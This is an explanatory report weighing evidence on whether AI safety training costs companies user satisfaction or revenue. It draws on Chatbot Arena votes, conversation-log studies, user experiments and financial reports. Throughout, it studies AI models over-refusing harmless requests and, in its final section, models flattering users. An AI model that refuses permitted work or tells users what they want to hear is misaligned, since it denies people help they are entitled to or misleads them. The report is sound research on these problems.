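# Does safety training cost AI companies user satisfaction or revenue? The evidence

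## What is being asked, and how safety training could cost money

Chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks for customers who pay by subscription or by usage. Their developers also train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and to soften other answers that could do harm. This is *safety training*, which some researchers call *harmlessness training*. An answer that declines to do what the user asked is a *refusal*. An *over-refusal* is a refusal of a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose.

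How safety training affects an AI company's business is an open question. Refusals annoy people, and annoyed customers can leave. But a bank that offers its customers a chatbot has reason to pay for one that won't embarrass it. Both effects could occur at once in different groups of customers, and the company's total revenue would show only the combined effect.

The answer matters because AI companies compete. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that if several companies have equally capable models and one makes its model safer but worse at some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to move to a rival. He thought even a 10% handicap might be prohibitive, since businesses that reach a model through a programming interface can switch suppliers easily. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which covers a method of shaping a model's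 behaviour through its earliest training data, similarly argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that add little complexity and sacrifice little capability. If safe behaviour loses no sales, a company has less reason to drop its safeguards, and can keep them without waiting for its rivals to adopt them or a law to require them.

AI companies describe this pressure themselves. Anthropic attributed a revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, to a "collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on several developers but the older version had committed Anthropic to its measures whatever the others did. In a narrower case, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would keep all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days to help it spot cyberattacks. The company acknowledged that the rule posed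 "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to Metz (2026), in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Competitors did not follow, and OpenAI announced its own zero-retention offer in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. In November Anthropic began to let business customers store the data themselves, but it kept the 30-day period and the automated scans.

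### How a chat model gets its manners

A chat model starts as a *base model*, which has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It can continue a document but makes no particular effort to help anyone. Everything after that is *post-training*, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a short account of how it goes for ChatGPT:

1. The company trains the model on example answers, written by people or by existing models, that show the behaviour it wants. The technical name is supervised fine-tuning.
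2. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes high-rated answers more likely and low-rated ones less likely.
3. Staff test the candidate for skill, safety and general feel. If it passes, a small number of users try it before the full release.

Some reward signals are scores from a *reward model*, a second model that typically learns what people prefer from their choices between two answers. Others come from a simple fixed function that checks the result, for instance whether the answer to a sum is right. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls these "verifiable rewards". The reward signals OpenAI lists cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answer.

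Safety enters at all three steps. Some example answers are refusals, one or more reward signals penalize harmful answers, and a failed safety test can block a launch. The middle step is the most likely to cost money, because the signals all act on the same model and the company has to choose their weights. If the company gives safety too much weight, the model can learn to refuse anything that resembles a forbidden request. Too much weight on pleasing users leads to *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is false or against their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, found that it had weakened the main signal limiting flattery, and withdrew the update within days.

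The apparent cost of safety training depends on what the safety-trained model is compared with. Leike reports that people testing OpenAI's early InstructGPT models preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the raw GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Post-training as a whole is plainly worth money, but that comparison did not account for content restrictions, which are the part in dispute. The ideal test would compare a model with a version that had the same post-training minus the safety part, but companies rarely release such versions.

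The usual term for the loss is *alignment tax*, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines as the extra cost of an aligned system (one that behaves as its makers intend) relative to an unaligned alternative, ranging from no tax to the loss of all performance. Leike divides it into lost performance, the expense of the work, and delay before release. Customers mainly notice lost performance, which in this section also includes the resulting loss of satisfaction and revenue. The narrower term *safety tax* means the drop in capability-test scores after safety training, which some researchers have found in reasoning models. Leike proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to restore it. If a model must write two answers and keep the better one to match its old standard, the tax is 100%. This measure works for weaker answers to maths problems but is less useful for firm refusals,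 since the model may refuse the second time too.

Leike notes that the tax can also be negative, because alignment training sometimes raises test scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, concludes that they should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that safety reduces usefulness.

### Three things that complaints mix up

Safety training is only one of a company's *safeguards*, the collective name for everything it does to prevent harmful use. The others work differently:

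- A *classifier* is a separate model that scans requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags. If it hands the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, that is a *fallback*.
- Account rules settle who may use a model and for what. Anthropic binds customers by contract to a usage policy and to a list of supported countries. It also limits its Mythos 5.1 model to customers in two verification programs, as Forkast reported.
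- Monitoring looks for misuse in stored conversations. The 30-day retention rule belongs here.

A refusal learned in training is part of the model and generally stays until the company trains a new version. Classifiers and account rules are separate from the model, and Anthropic says it regularly updates both based on how people use its models. So if customers leave because of a classifier, the company may be able to fix the problem quickly and cheaply, and their leaving is weak evidence of what safety training costs.

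Users can see that a request failed, but not why. When customers complained in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 was downgrading some of their requests, the company cited national security and a clause in its terms of service that forbids customers to build competing AI systems with the model (Fortune, 2026). The clause is ordinary commercial self-protection. Neither reason has much to do with teaching a model to be harmless, yet such complaints easily become part of arguments about "safety". Research also groups different reasons together, though the problem is milder. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of public chat logs, counts any answer that declines the request as a refusal, whether the stated reason is safety, policy or the model's own limits.

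### From a refusal to lost revenue

For safety training to cost a company money, several things have to happen in order: the model refuses or gives a duller answer, the user thinks less of it, the user abandons the conversation, the user later cancels or spends less, and the company's revenue falls. Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps.

| Step | What one can measure | Who has the data |
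|---|---|---|
| Refusal or duller answer | Answers to fixed sets of test prompts | Anyone |
| Worse rating | Votes between two answers; ratings in experiments | Researchers and companies |
| Abandoned conversation | *Re-engagement*: whether the user sends another message | Companies; researchers for a few public logs |
| Cancelled account | *Churn*: users or customers who leave for good | Companies |
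| Lower revenue | Spending by customer, before and after a change | Companies; totals in some filings |

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training across languages and found that a substantial part of the loss in quality could not be explained by outright refusals. Counting only refusals therefore understates the loss.

The most striking numbers come from user ratings. In an analysis by Stefan Pasch, cited by Kireyev, refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's *win rate* on the voting site Chatbot Arena (the share of side-by-side comparisons in which users prefer its answer) from 36% to 8%. A drop like this is a *refusal penalty*. But voting is free, and someone can vote against a refusal and keep paying for the product that gave it.

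Abandoned conversations are more closely tied to revenue because they reflect what users do. But Kireyev states that the study measures drop-off within a conversation, not the loss of accounts. The closest evidence connecting the two is a 2020 study of a banking chatbot, also cited there, in which a single failure to make progress came before about 45% of long-term abandonments. This suggests a link but doesn't show that the failures caused users to leave, and a bank's bot that misunderstands a transfer is very different from a chat model that deliberately refuses a request.

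A company can also lose revenue without anyone cancelling. Anthropic's revenue is largely consumption-based, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, a summary of the company's prospectus for investors, so a customer who sends fewer requests pays less straight away. The person who gets a refusal may also not be the one who pays. The prospectus, as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" for sales to businesses, because people try Claude on their own and then press for it at work. A refusal on a free account could in principle lose Anthropic a business contract a year later, but no public data would show the connection.

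The companies could find out much of this. OpenAI runs A/B tests, giving some users a new version while others keep the old one, and compares their clicks, preferences and patterns of use. Kireyev explains why outsiders can't do the same. Testing refusals means deliberately answering risky prompts that the policy would decline. Businesses that rent a model can't adjust how often it refuses, and if they switch to another supplier's model, the skill, style, speed and price change at the same time.

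Financial reports are of limited help. PitchBook (2026) had no figures by customer group, so in June 2026 it had to estimate how much Anthropic's existing customers were spending. It put the figure at 140% of what they had spent earlier, or perhaps as high as 170%. Published totals combine the effects of many causes. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow for the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributed this partly to the data retention rule, along with several unpopular models, a strong rival from OpenAI and possibly the season. Nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

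### Adding it up

A simple piece of accounting keeps the evidence in proportion:

**total cost = (share of requests affected × loss per affected request) − losses that safe behaviour prevents**

Most studies measure the second term, the loss per affected request, which is easy to mistake for the total. Kireyev's largest sample consists of conversations with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 whose first prompt had at least a slight risk score. The model refused 16.3% of them, and a refusal lowered the chance that the user wrote again by 13.4 percentage points. That is a big effect, given that only 36 to 41% of users who got an answer wrote again. Averaged over all the conversations in this sample, the loss is about 2.2 points (0.163 × 13.4). Most traffic is less risky, so the average loss across all conversations would be smaller. If risky openings made up 39% of conversations, as they did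 in one of Kireyev's samples of general traffic, it would be roughly 0.9 points; at 5% it would be 0.1. These estimates leave out refusals of prompts with no risk score, and no one has published a rate for converting re-engagement into revenue.

The share affected varies with the safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions were blocked.

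An average refusal rate can also understate the effect of refusals, because some users get far more of them than others. A security tester or a crime novelist may get them every day, while an accountant never sees one. An estimate of lost revenue should weight refusals by how much each customer spends, which can vary widely. The New Republic reports that two business clients account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. A safeguard that affected 1% of requests could be expensive if those requests came from one of those two clients.

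The last term is the hardest to estimate. Safe behaviour may prevent lawsuits, scandals and bans, but these are rare and large, so a year without one does not show how much the safeguards saved. Some of the benefit also goes to competitors. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. So a company that prevents such an incident bears the whole cost of its safeguards but keeps only part of the gain, and safety could be profitable for the industry as a whole while losing money for the firm that provides it.

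### Correlation and cause

The loss per affected request should include only what the refusal caused. A simple comparison of refused and answered users can greatly overstate that loss, as Kireyev's figures for Koala-13b, an early open chat model, show. Among users who sent risky prompts, those it refused were 21 percentage points less likely to write again than those it answered. The refusals did not necessarily cause this gap. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the answer, perhaps because they were only testing the model, and the riskiest prompts also draw the most refusals. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. When Kireyev used this variation to compare users who had sent similar prompts, the gap shrank to 3 points, too small to tell apart from zero.

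The correction changed the estimate far less for the older GPT-4 versions, and most of the apparent gap remained. A raw gap therefore doesn't reliably show the size of the true gap until it is corrected.

Comparing whole companies has the same difficulty, with fewer ways around it. Leike suggests that safety limits may have lost OpenAI customers for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. DALL·E 2 launched with stricter limits than Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and was less widely adopted than either. Leike added that this was only a correlation, as the products differed in several other ways. Stable Diffusion, for example, was free to download.

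## How users vote when a model refuses

Chatbot Arena, the source of the best-known figures on the refusal penalty, is a free website where people compare chat models without knowing which is which. It began in 2023 as a university project and, according to Arena's *FAQ*, now supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation or vote immediately for one of the answers, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Because both models get the same prompt, the site also records how people vote when one model refuses and the other doesn't.

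### Five kinds of answer

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, started with 57,477 of these comparisons and kept the 49,938 with only one user prompt. Votes on longer chats are harder to interpret because people may rephrase a request or try to persuade the model to ignore its limits. Pasch searched the remaining answers, almost 100,000 in total, for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", and labelled 3,500 answers from the comparisons this turned up. He then trained a small language model, RoBERTa-Large, to apply the same labels to the rest. On labelled answers held back from training, RoBERTa-Large was right 88% of the time.

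In an *ethical refusal*, the model declines the task on grounds of law, safety or propriety. In a *technical refusal*, it declines because it lacks the information or ability, as when someone asks for the current gold price. In a *disclaimer*, it raises the same kind of concern but does at least part of the task. In one of Pasch's examples, a model states that it does not encourage gambling and then supplies the betting formula. Everything else counts as a normal answer. A refusal that offers help with something else is still a refusal, and one that gives both ethical and technical reasons counts as ethical.

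| Type of answer | Share of answers | Win | Loss | Tie | Win against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.16% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.24% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.74% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.66% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3.21% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |

A win rate of 36% is about average here, because almost a third of comparisons end in a tie. (Pasch's data has only three outcomes, so the ties presumably include the "both are bad" votes.) Ethical refusals lost about six times as often as they won. When the other model simply answered the prompt, they won only one comparison in 25 (last column).

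Refusals are short, and Arena voters tend to prefer longer answers, so some of the penalty could be for brevity. Pasch checked this with a regression that controlled for the length of both answers, their similarity to the prompt, the type of the opposing answer and the models involved. An ethical refusal was still associated with a win rate 37 percentage points lower, and a technical refusal with one 21 points lower. The 37-point drop is larger than the win rate of normal answers, which can happen because this kind of regression adds separate effects together. The exact size therefore means little, but differences in length don't fully explain the penalty.

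Pasch suspects that ethical refusals do worse with voters than technical ones because they sound like a judgment of the person asking. That may be right, but the votes also fit another explanation, which is that ethical refusals are compared with better answers. When one model says it can't look up the gold price, a rival that gives a price may have invented it, and some voters will notice. But when one model declines to write a crude joke, a rival that writes one has given the user what they asked for.

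*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to sort 3,200 pairs of requests and answers. It found that most models still justify their refusals on ethical grounds, which is unpopular with users and shifts the blame onto them.

### Warnings cost far less than refusals

Answers with ethical disclaimers won 38% of their comparisons, slightly more than normal answers did, but this doesn't show that users like warnings. A prompt that leads one model to add a warning may well lead the other to refuse, and an answer with a warning easily beats a refusal. Against normal answers, those with disclaimers won only 27% of the time, and the regression estimates a penalty of about 7 points for them.

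So users object mostly to not getting help, and much less to the ethical remark. On a borderline request, a model that answers with a caveat loses only a small part of the user approval it would lose by refusing. This option exists only when the answer itself is safe to give, which rules out requests such as instructions for making a nerve agent.

The disclaimer figures are also the least reliable in the study. Ethical disclaimers made up 2.9% of the hand-labelled answers, or about 100 examples, and the classifier learned the category from only some of those. It was 88% accurate overall, but that is weak evidence of how well it recognises such a rare type.

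### Wording and subject matter

Longer ethical refusals won more often, with a win rate 9 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length. Ethical refusals that stayed closer to the content of the prompt also won more often, but by only 1.6 points per standard deviation. For technical refusals, closeness to the prompt helped a little more (2.5 points), and length made no clear difference.

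Pasch sensibly concludes that developers should avoid formulaic refusals and offer reasons or alternatives, but the length result supports this advice less strongly than it seems to. A long "refusal" may contain some of the help the user wanted, or it may be a disclaimer that the classifier mislabelled, and disclaimers win far more often than refusals. Researchers can't separate these possibilities using votes alone, but they can with experiments that change only the wording.

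Voters are somewhat more forgiving of a refusal when the request is plainly bad. Pasch ran every prompt that had drawn an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags categories such as violence, hate and illegal activity. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Even for flagged prompts, voters chose the other answer about four times as often as the refusal.

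The tool did not flag 70% of the refused prompts. These included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, and many were probably over-refused. But the tool misses some harmful prompts, so 70% is not a measured rate of over-refusal. The results by category are less reliable. Pasch reports win rates of 15 to 17% for refusals of hate speech and illegal requests, but the hate category has only 41 prompts. The table also lists identical results for sexual and violent prompts, although one group is more than five times the size of the other.

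### The effect on a model's average and its ranking

A penalty this steep does little to a model's average, because ethical refusals are rare. They made up 2.66% of answers and won 28 points less often than normal answers:

**0.0266 × 28 points ≈ 0.7 points**

A model that refused at this rate would therefore win about 35.3% of its comparisons instead of 36%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the model would have won at the normal rate if it had answered. The normal rate comes mostly from ordinary prompts, while models mostly refuse sensitive ones. On sensitive prompts, a model that answers often faces a rival that refuses, so it might win more than 36% of the time. With the 37-point regression estimate, the model's overall win rate would instead fall by about 1 percentage point.

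If the classifier had mistaken some normal answers for ethical refusals, refusals would look more common and better liked than they were. An error rate of just 1% would put about 870 normal answers in the refusal group, a third of its total. The 2.66% figure is also an average over many models, and a model that refused 10% of prompts would lose nearly 3 points.

What such a loss does to a model's place on the leaderboard depends on how Arena turns votes into ratings. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which infers each model's strength from its results against all the others. On the usual scale, borrowed from chess, the expected score of model A against model B is

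**1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))**

Two evenly matched models each score 50%, and a lead of 400 rating points means ten-to-one odds of winning. If a tie counts as half a win, normal answers in Pasch's data score 51.5% and ethical refusals 28.5%. Multiplying that 23-percentage-point gap by the refusal rate of 2.66% gives a loss of 0.6 percentage points in the average score, or about 4 rating points between closely matched models. At a refusal rate of 10%, the loss would be about 16 rating points.

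For comparison, companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names and publish only the ones they like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the practice as unfair. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* called the benefit minimal and put it at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An average rate of ethical refusals lowers a model's score by less than that.

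In the overall ranking, a refusal counts like any other answer. Since 2024 the site has also offered *style control*, which adjusts ratings for length and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists, according to LMSYS (2024), the group then running Arena. This may offset any penalty a refusal receives for being short, but it doesn't adjust for the refusal itself. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* mentions a separate category for refusal handling. Under the site's 2026 rules, a developer may choose the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation begins (Arena, 2026). The rated version may therefore refuse more or less often than the one customers use.

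Free votes could affect a company's finances through rankings. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. A few rating points could matter to a company competing for first place but would hardly matter to one ranked in the middle.

### AI judges are more lenient than voters

Developers increasingly have one model grade the answers of another, because human graders are slow and expensive. They use the grades to compare models and as reward signals in training. If the AI judge rates refusals higher than users do, training can produce a model that refuses more than users want, without the problem appearing in the company's own scores.

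Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, tested for such a gap by asking two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, to judge the same Arena comparisons. Each model could pick the better answer or call a tie.

| Judge | Normal answers: win | Ethical refusals: win | Ethical refusals: loss | Ethical refusals: tie | Technical refusals: win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 36% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 16% |
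| GPT-4o | 46% | 31% | 50% | 19% | 27% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50% | 27% | 58% | 15% | 24% |

The jump from 8% to 31% overstates the difference because the AI judges declare far fewer ties, which gives every type of answer more wins. The ratio of wins to losses is a fairer comparison. For ethical refusals, it was 0.16 with human voters, 0.62 with GPT-4o and 0.46 with Llama. For technical refusals, it varied much less, at 0.35, 0.45 and 0.37 respectively. The AI judges' leniency therefore seems specific to ethical refusals. Pasch attributes it to the judges' own safety training but did not test that explanation. Both judges still chose normal answers over refusals by a wide margin.

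*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) at first seems to contradict this. The researchers studied comparisons on which human annotators had disagreed, using prompts from a collection made for harmlessness training. When one answer complied and the other refused, an AI judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that relies on an AI judge. For 21 of these prompts, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge chose the complying answer every time.

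The two results are compatible because they compare AI judges with different people. Arena voters reject ethical refusals almost unanimously, so a judge that sometimes accepts one seems too lenient. Zhang and colleagues picked cases that split the annotators, and compared with those annotators, the same sort of judge seems too harsh on refusals. Whether an AI judge favors refusals too much therefore depends on whose opinion the company wants it to match.

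In one of the two datasets, four annotators compared each pair of answers and disagreed on about 39% of pairs. Refusals were a recurring cause. Some disputes were over whether to refuse at all, others over which of two refusals was better. Reward models trained on this data favoured one answer about as strongly when people had disagreed as when they had agreed. A company that trains this way overlooks the minority's preferences, and its product's refusals may please some customers while irritating others.

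AI judges also score some kinds of refusal higher than others. In *Diverging Preferences*, when both answers were refusals, those that urged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time and lost 12%, while those that plainly stated an inability to comply won 22% and lost 71%. Even refusals that criticised the user's request or values won 65% of the time and lost 25%. If Pasch is right that users resent being judged, a company that trains its model on such scores could end up with more of the refusals its customers like least.

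Developers can correct for this leniency by giving the judge a narrower task. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to check answers to harmless prompts and reward the model for not refusing. A separate reward model scores helpfulness, and the training signal is the average of the two rewards. Pasch's judges had only a general instruction to choose the better answer, so their leniency doesn't carry over to a judge with a specific rule about refusals.

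### From voters to paying customers

Arena's voters are not a sample of any company's customers. Willison describes them as a community of model enthusiasts, and some presumably submit forbidden requests just to see which model will comply, and would therefore vote against a refusal. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that the most active 1% of voters had cast 22% of them. Voters with at least ten earlier votes chose "both are bad" 2.6 percentage points more often than less experienced voters did in the same month.

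Their data also allows a cruder estimate of how much refusals matter. About 5% of the comparisons in the vote log are marked as involving a refusal. Voters chose "both are bad" in 17.1% of all comparisons, and in 16.6% when the marked ones are left out. These totals imply that voters rejected both answers in roughly a quarter of the comparisons with a refusal. Refusals annoyed people, but they account for very little of the dissatisfaction on the site.

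Chen and colleagues also followed pairs of models that had not changed over the period. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and almost as fast when they excluded refusals, so voters' standards had gone up. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model in a pair kept winning at the same rate, so voters' comparisons between answers were more stable than their judgments of whether an answer was good enough. This is mildly reassuring about Pasch's win rates, which are based on comparisons. It also means that growing complaints about a chatbot are poor evidence that its maker has tightened its safety training.

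A bigger problem is that the votes are old. Pasch's comparisons involve models from 2023 and 2024, and Chen and colleagues' log ends in August 2024, though they published in November 2026. Later models may refuse different requests and word their refusals differently. The size of today's penalty for refusing is therefore unknown, though it is unlikely to have become a benefit.

Pasch also did not adjust for the prompt in the main regression. Both models in each comparison received the same request, so the preference for the answer over the refusal is real. But requests that one model refuses and another answers are an unusual sample, and the penalty on them is weak evidence about requests that every model refuses.

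Voting differs from buying in two ways. On Arena, a rival answer appears next to the refusal, and choosing it takes one click. A ChatGPT subscriber who gets a refusal would have to open another product to find an alternative, so the vote probably exaggerates the commercial loss. Kireyev's conversation logs are closer to the subscriber's situation, because the user has a single model and either writes again or leaves. The anonymous vote also leaves out most of what a company could gain by refusing. Voters don't know whose model they are judging, so a reputation for safety can't win votes, and they don't have to deal with the consequences of a harmful answer.

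## Experiments on how people react to refusals and to flattery

Arena's votes left open why long refusals do better than short ones. An experiment can hold the request fixed and change only the answer.

### One request, five answers

For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person rated eight chatbot answers. Before each request, participants read a motive and imagined having it. All 20 requests looked harmless on their own, such as "How do vaccines work?", but the motive made some of them suspect. For example, someone asking for classic jokes was either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or a person looking for jokes that could offend a particular group.

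GPT-4o wrote five answers to every request:

- a direct refusal, which declines without giving a reason
- an explained refusal
- a redirection, which declines but offers related, safer information
- *partial compliance*, which gives general information without usable detail and never mentions that anything is missing
- full compliance

Each participant saw four full answers and one refusal of each kind (partial compliance counted as a refusal). In one group, requests with harmful motives got the refusals and requests with harmless motives got the full answers, as they would with a perfect safeguard. In the other group, this was reversed. Ratings ran from 1 to 7.

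| Type of answer | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance (score) | 5.52 | 5.49 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance (change) | −1.41 | −1.21 | +1.11 | −0.94 |
| Explained refusal (change) | −2.68 | −2.19 | +2.31 | −1.10 |
| Redirection (change) | −2.74 | −2.25 | +2.27 | −1.77 |
| Direct refusal (change) | −3.45 | −2.98 | +2.85 | −2.63 |

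A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by almost three and a half points on a scale that spans six. Adding an explanation recovered 0.77 points, a bit over a fifth of the loss. Since refusals with and without an explanation both give no help, this gain is a fair estimate of what better wording alone can do. Partial compliance recovered about 60% of the loss, but it also gives the user some information. Most of the possible improvement therefore seems to come from helping more rather than refusing more gracefully. Consistent with this, Arena voters penalized warnings far less than refusals.

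*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial in two earlier experiments, the first on things the model was unable to do and the second on things its policies ruled out. Here too, participants found brief, unexplained denials the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked denials that diverted them to something else, whereas Zheng's participants rated redirections about the same as explained refusals. An offer of related information may be of little use to someone whose original question was ordinary.

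### How much the motive matters

The type of answer accounted for 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the chatbot's behaviour, while the user's motive accounted for 0.04%. Participants imagining a harmful purpose still preferred full answers, so a company can't use ratings like these to decide which requests it should refuse.

Zheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people with harmful motives react worse to refusals than people with harmless ones. Their regression doesn't support this. It includes separate effects for the motive, the answer, and whether the safeguard treated the motive correctly, but in this design the first two together determine the third. The separate coefficients therefore have no clear meaning, though their sums still give the average rating for each combination of motive and answer. By those averages, participants with a harmful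 motive were about 0.7 points *more* satisfied with a direct refusal than participants with a harmless one, and the two groups rated partial compliance about equally. This agrees with the Arena data, where refusals of flagged prompts lost somewhat less often than refusals of unflagged ones.

The paper's best predictor of satisfaction was how well an answer matched the participant's expectations, which explained up to 73% of the variation. But participants gave both ratings in the same short questionnaire, and someone annoyed by an answer would probably mark it down on both. The result therefore may not mean that managing expectations would make users more satisfied.

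Two features of the study limit what a company can learn from it. First, the requests were so clearly innocent that refusing them was over-refusal, and people may be more forgiving of refusals when a request is openly dangerous. Second, partial compliance, as the researchers define it, is deliberately vague and hides that it withholds anything. Participants rated it as slightly more transparent than a refusal that openly gave its reasons, but they saw each answer once and didn't need the information, so they had little chance to notice that something was missing. A paying customer who relies on the answer might notice, and might then trust the product less than if it had refused. Safe-completion training, which teaches a model to help as far as it safely can, has a similar aim but doesn't depend on concealment.

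### Who gets the blame

Linguists treat a refusal as a threat to "face", the self-image people try to maintain in front of others. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* applies this idea to chat models and sorts refusals by the reason they give. A claim of inability puts the responsibility on the model, a reference to policy puts it on the company's rules, and an ethical objection puts it on the user. The taxonomy also covers ways of softening a refusal, such as apologizing, hedging, expressing sympathy or offering an alternative.

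The 16 models in the study softened their refusals mainly by offering or supplying safer alternatives, and much less through the apologies and tact that people use with each other. They complied fully with 17% of the 200 harmful prompts and partially with 4%. The 4% is not comparable with Zheng's partial compliance because, in this study's taxonomy, partial compliance means delivering a recognisable part of what the user asked for, and safe general information counts as a refusal with an alternative.

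The study classifies wording but doesn't measure how people react to it. Its warning that moralising refusals may leave users feeling shamed or provoked is plausible, and fits Pasch's suspicion that people resent being judged. To test it, researchers would have to keep the request and the amount of help constant and change only the reason given.

### Reward models prefer other refusals than users do

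Partial compliance may be the kind of refusal users dislike least, but training does not seem to produce much of it. When Zheng and colleagues tested nine chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partial compliance was less common than other kinds of refusal, and it was rarest when the prompt included a harmful motive.

The researchers then gave the same five types of answer to five openly available reward models, and to GPT-4o as a judge. The models often ranked partial compliance lowest among the refusals. When the request came with a harmful motive, several ranked direct refusal, the option users liked least, first. On a second set of 440 requests that sounded harmful in themselves, two reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower.

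This could explain why partial compliance is rare, but the researchers didn't train a model on these scores to test it. There is also a good reason to score partially compliant answers low, because they are vague by design and a vague answer to an ordinary question is a bad one. A reward model that learned to favour vagueness on sensitive topics might favour it on other topics too.

If the grading is the cause, a company could regain some user satisfaction without giving out anything dangerous. In Zheng's experiment, satisfaction differed by about two points between the best and worst ways of withholding the same detail.

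### Flattery brings people back

Safety training also has to remove habits that users enjoy. Flattery is the best-studied example, and the update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 showed that users' clicks can encourage it.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is in AI models. Eleven widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

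Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. All ratings below are on seven-point scales.

| Effect of a flattering reply | Imagined dispute, reply from an AI | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | Live chat about a real conflict |
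|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People liked being flattered, though it made them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. In the live chat, flattery raised their stated likelihood of returning with similar questions by 13% and their trust in the chatbot's competence and integrity by 8 to 9%. A warmer, more human tone had no significant effect on quality ratings or the likelihood of returning, so a company that trains its model to disagree more often can't count on a friendly tone to offset any loss of user satisfaction.

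The 13% probably overstates what a company would lose, because the experiment compared flattery with condemnation. According to their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few companies would want a model that condemns its users by default, and a balanced answer would presumably fall somewhere between the two. The experiment had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. That suggests a company could remove a good deal of flattery before users noticed.

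Each answer without flattery has a modest effect compared with Zheng's results. A direct refusal lowered willingness to use the chatbot again by 2.98 points, about as much as three to five answers without flattery, though the comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed. But refusals are rare, while personal advice is among the most common uses of chatbots. Removing flattery could therefore cause a larger total loss than keeping refusals, if the loss per request is multiplied by the share of requests affected, as in the first section.

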